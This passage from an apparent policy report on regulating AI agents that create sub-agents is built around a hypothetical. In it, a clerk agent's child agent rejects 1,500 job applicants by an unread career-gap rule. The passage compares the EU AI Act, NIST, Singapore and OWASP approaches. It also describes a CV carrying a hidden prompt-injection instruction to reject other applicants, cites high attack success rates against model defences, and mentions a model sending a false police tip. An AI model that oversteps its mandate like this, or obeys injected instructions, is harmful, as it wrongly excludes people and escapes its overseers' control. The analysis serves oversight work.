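After 2,000 applications arrive in a week, a manager tells the clerk to reduce them to a manageable number. The clerk writes a sub-agent, with no permissions beyond the clerk's own, that ranks the applicants and rejects 1,500 of them by email. One of its instructions, which nobody has read, is to reject anyone with a career gap of more than a year. This excludes many people who took parental leave or were ill.

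The clerk alone would probably not be high-risk, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks in areas such as recruitment if they involve no profiling. But ranking applicants is a high-risk use. A regulator would probably ask what the company had allowed the clerk to create, and conclude that the company was operating a high-risk system without documentation, assessment or proper oversight. The company could object that the intended purpose never changed, because the Act defines this as the use the provider intended, and nobody at the company intended the clerk to rank anyone. This objection has some force if the Act is read literally, but the manager's vague request weakens it, and accepting it would reward companies for leaving their agents unsupervised.

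The four texts would distribute responsibility roughly as follows:

| | Model provider | Harness maker | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (binding) | Document the model for firms that build on it; assess and reduce serious risks if it is among the most capable models | Agree in writing to supply the information the company needs, unless the harness is free and open-source | Documentation, assessment, logs, oversight and incident reports |
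| NIST (voluntary) | No separate role | Offer a secure harness that can constrain the agent | Give the child its own identity and narrow, short-lived access; keep a record it cannot alter |
| Singapore (voluntary) | Meet the obligations in its contract with the company | Meet the obligations in its contract with the company | Limit the clerk's access, name responsible people and require approval for serious actions |
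| OWASP (industry advice) | No separate role | No separate role | Narrow the child's permissions when the clerk delegates to it |

The company has most of the duties under every text, which is reasonable here because it chose the clerk's permissions and its manager gave the instruction. But the harness maker's share looks small given how much the harness determines. The company would find its duties hard to meet if it could not narrow a child's tools or require approval before a child started, as in some of the products described earlier. The written agreement that the AI Act requires covers information and technical access, but does not oblige the harness maker to add these controls.

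The NIST advice would have helped investigators more than applicants, because a child agent with its own identity and a five-minute credential could still have sent 1,500 emails. Singapore's approval rule would have stopped the emails if the company had classed rejections as serious actions.

The company would also have to report serious incidents under the AI Act, which include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection law and discrimination law, both in force today, could also apply regardless of which agent made the decision.

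In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The document is aimed mainly at AI developers, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, the document treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident. On that reading, if an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to reject everyone else, an agent that followed it would not have caused a control incident.

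### Approving every agent

The strictest position is that no agent should act until someone has approved its definition. Goswami's Agentic JWT comes close to this, since its server refuses a token to any agent with an unregistered definition. Many companies want a weaker rule that gives every agent a separate identity. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's analysis of responses to a NIST request for information, includes Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation in this group. Some of the group's members sell identity services, so they would gain from such a rule.

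Individual approval would have exposed the clerk's child agent if the reviewer had read its instructions carefully, but the number of agents makes careful review hard to sustain. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, points out in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* that agents can exist for seconds and people can copy them at scale. With 40 child agents per job, reviewers would soon approve them by habit, as the testers did with Claude Code's prompts.

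Supporters can reply that software could approve harmless sub-agents automatically and send only the dangerous ones to people for review. That would be manageable, but somebody would first have to define "harmless", and the software would then approve most sub-agents by applying that definition.

### Approving the generator and its limits

Luo and Leon-Garcia's behavioural envelope relies on limits for new agents that people approve and ordinary code enforces. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers) and the security company CrowdStrike support part of this approach, arguing in filings for at least one layer of fixed enforcement outside the model. Other filings cited attacks that got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time.

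The clerk's child agent needed only to read applications and send email, so neither limiting its tools nor attenuating its permissions would have stopped it. A limit on its purpose might have, but the harness would need some way to detect that the task had changed from "reduce the pile" to "reject applicants".

One answer is to control consequential actions directly. The company could let the clerk send receipts from a fixed template and require a person to approve any message that rejects someone. This works no matter which agent writes the message or how its instructions describe the job. The company has to foresee which actions are consequential. That is easy in recruitment but much harder for a general agent with shell access. Still, listing a few dozen serious actions is more realistic than reviewing thousands of agent definitions. It also fits the reading of the AI Act under which documented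 limits make a child agent part of ordinary operation.

### Regulating outcomes

A legislator could also ignore a system's internal structure and make companies liable for the harm it causes. The EU has done this for some kinds of damage through its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. If a sub-agent generated at run time injured someone or destroyed a private person's files, liability would not depend on whether anyone had registered the sub-agent.

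In the US, protection against agents' fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card regulation, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at a conference panel described in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. She thinks trust in agents will need further regulation in the long term.

Liability doesn't go out of date when harnesses change, but it has gaps. The directive does not cover discrimination, so the rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws. Liability also applies only after the harm, and only if someone notices. The Mitiga co-founder cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days.

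People who have been harmed also need evidence, and a child agent that existed for four seconds may have left none. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. This would give companies a financial reason to keep their child agents' instructions, even though no rule requires them to. The applicants with career gaps would still have to suspect that something was wrong, and they received only an ordinary rejection email.
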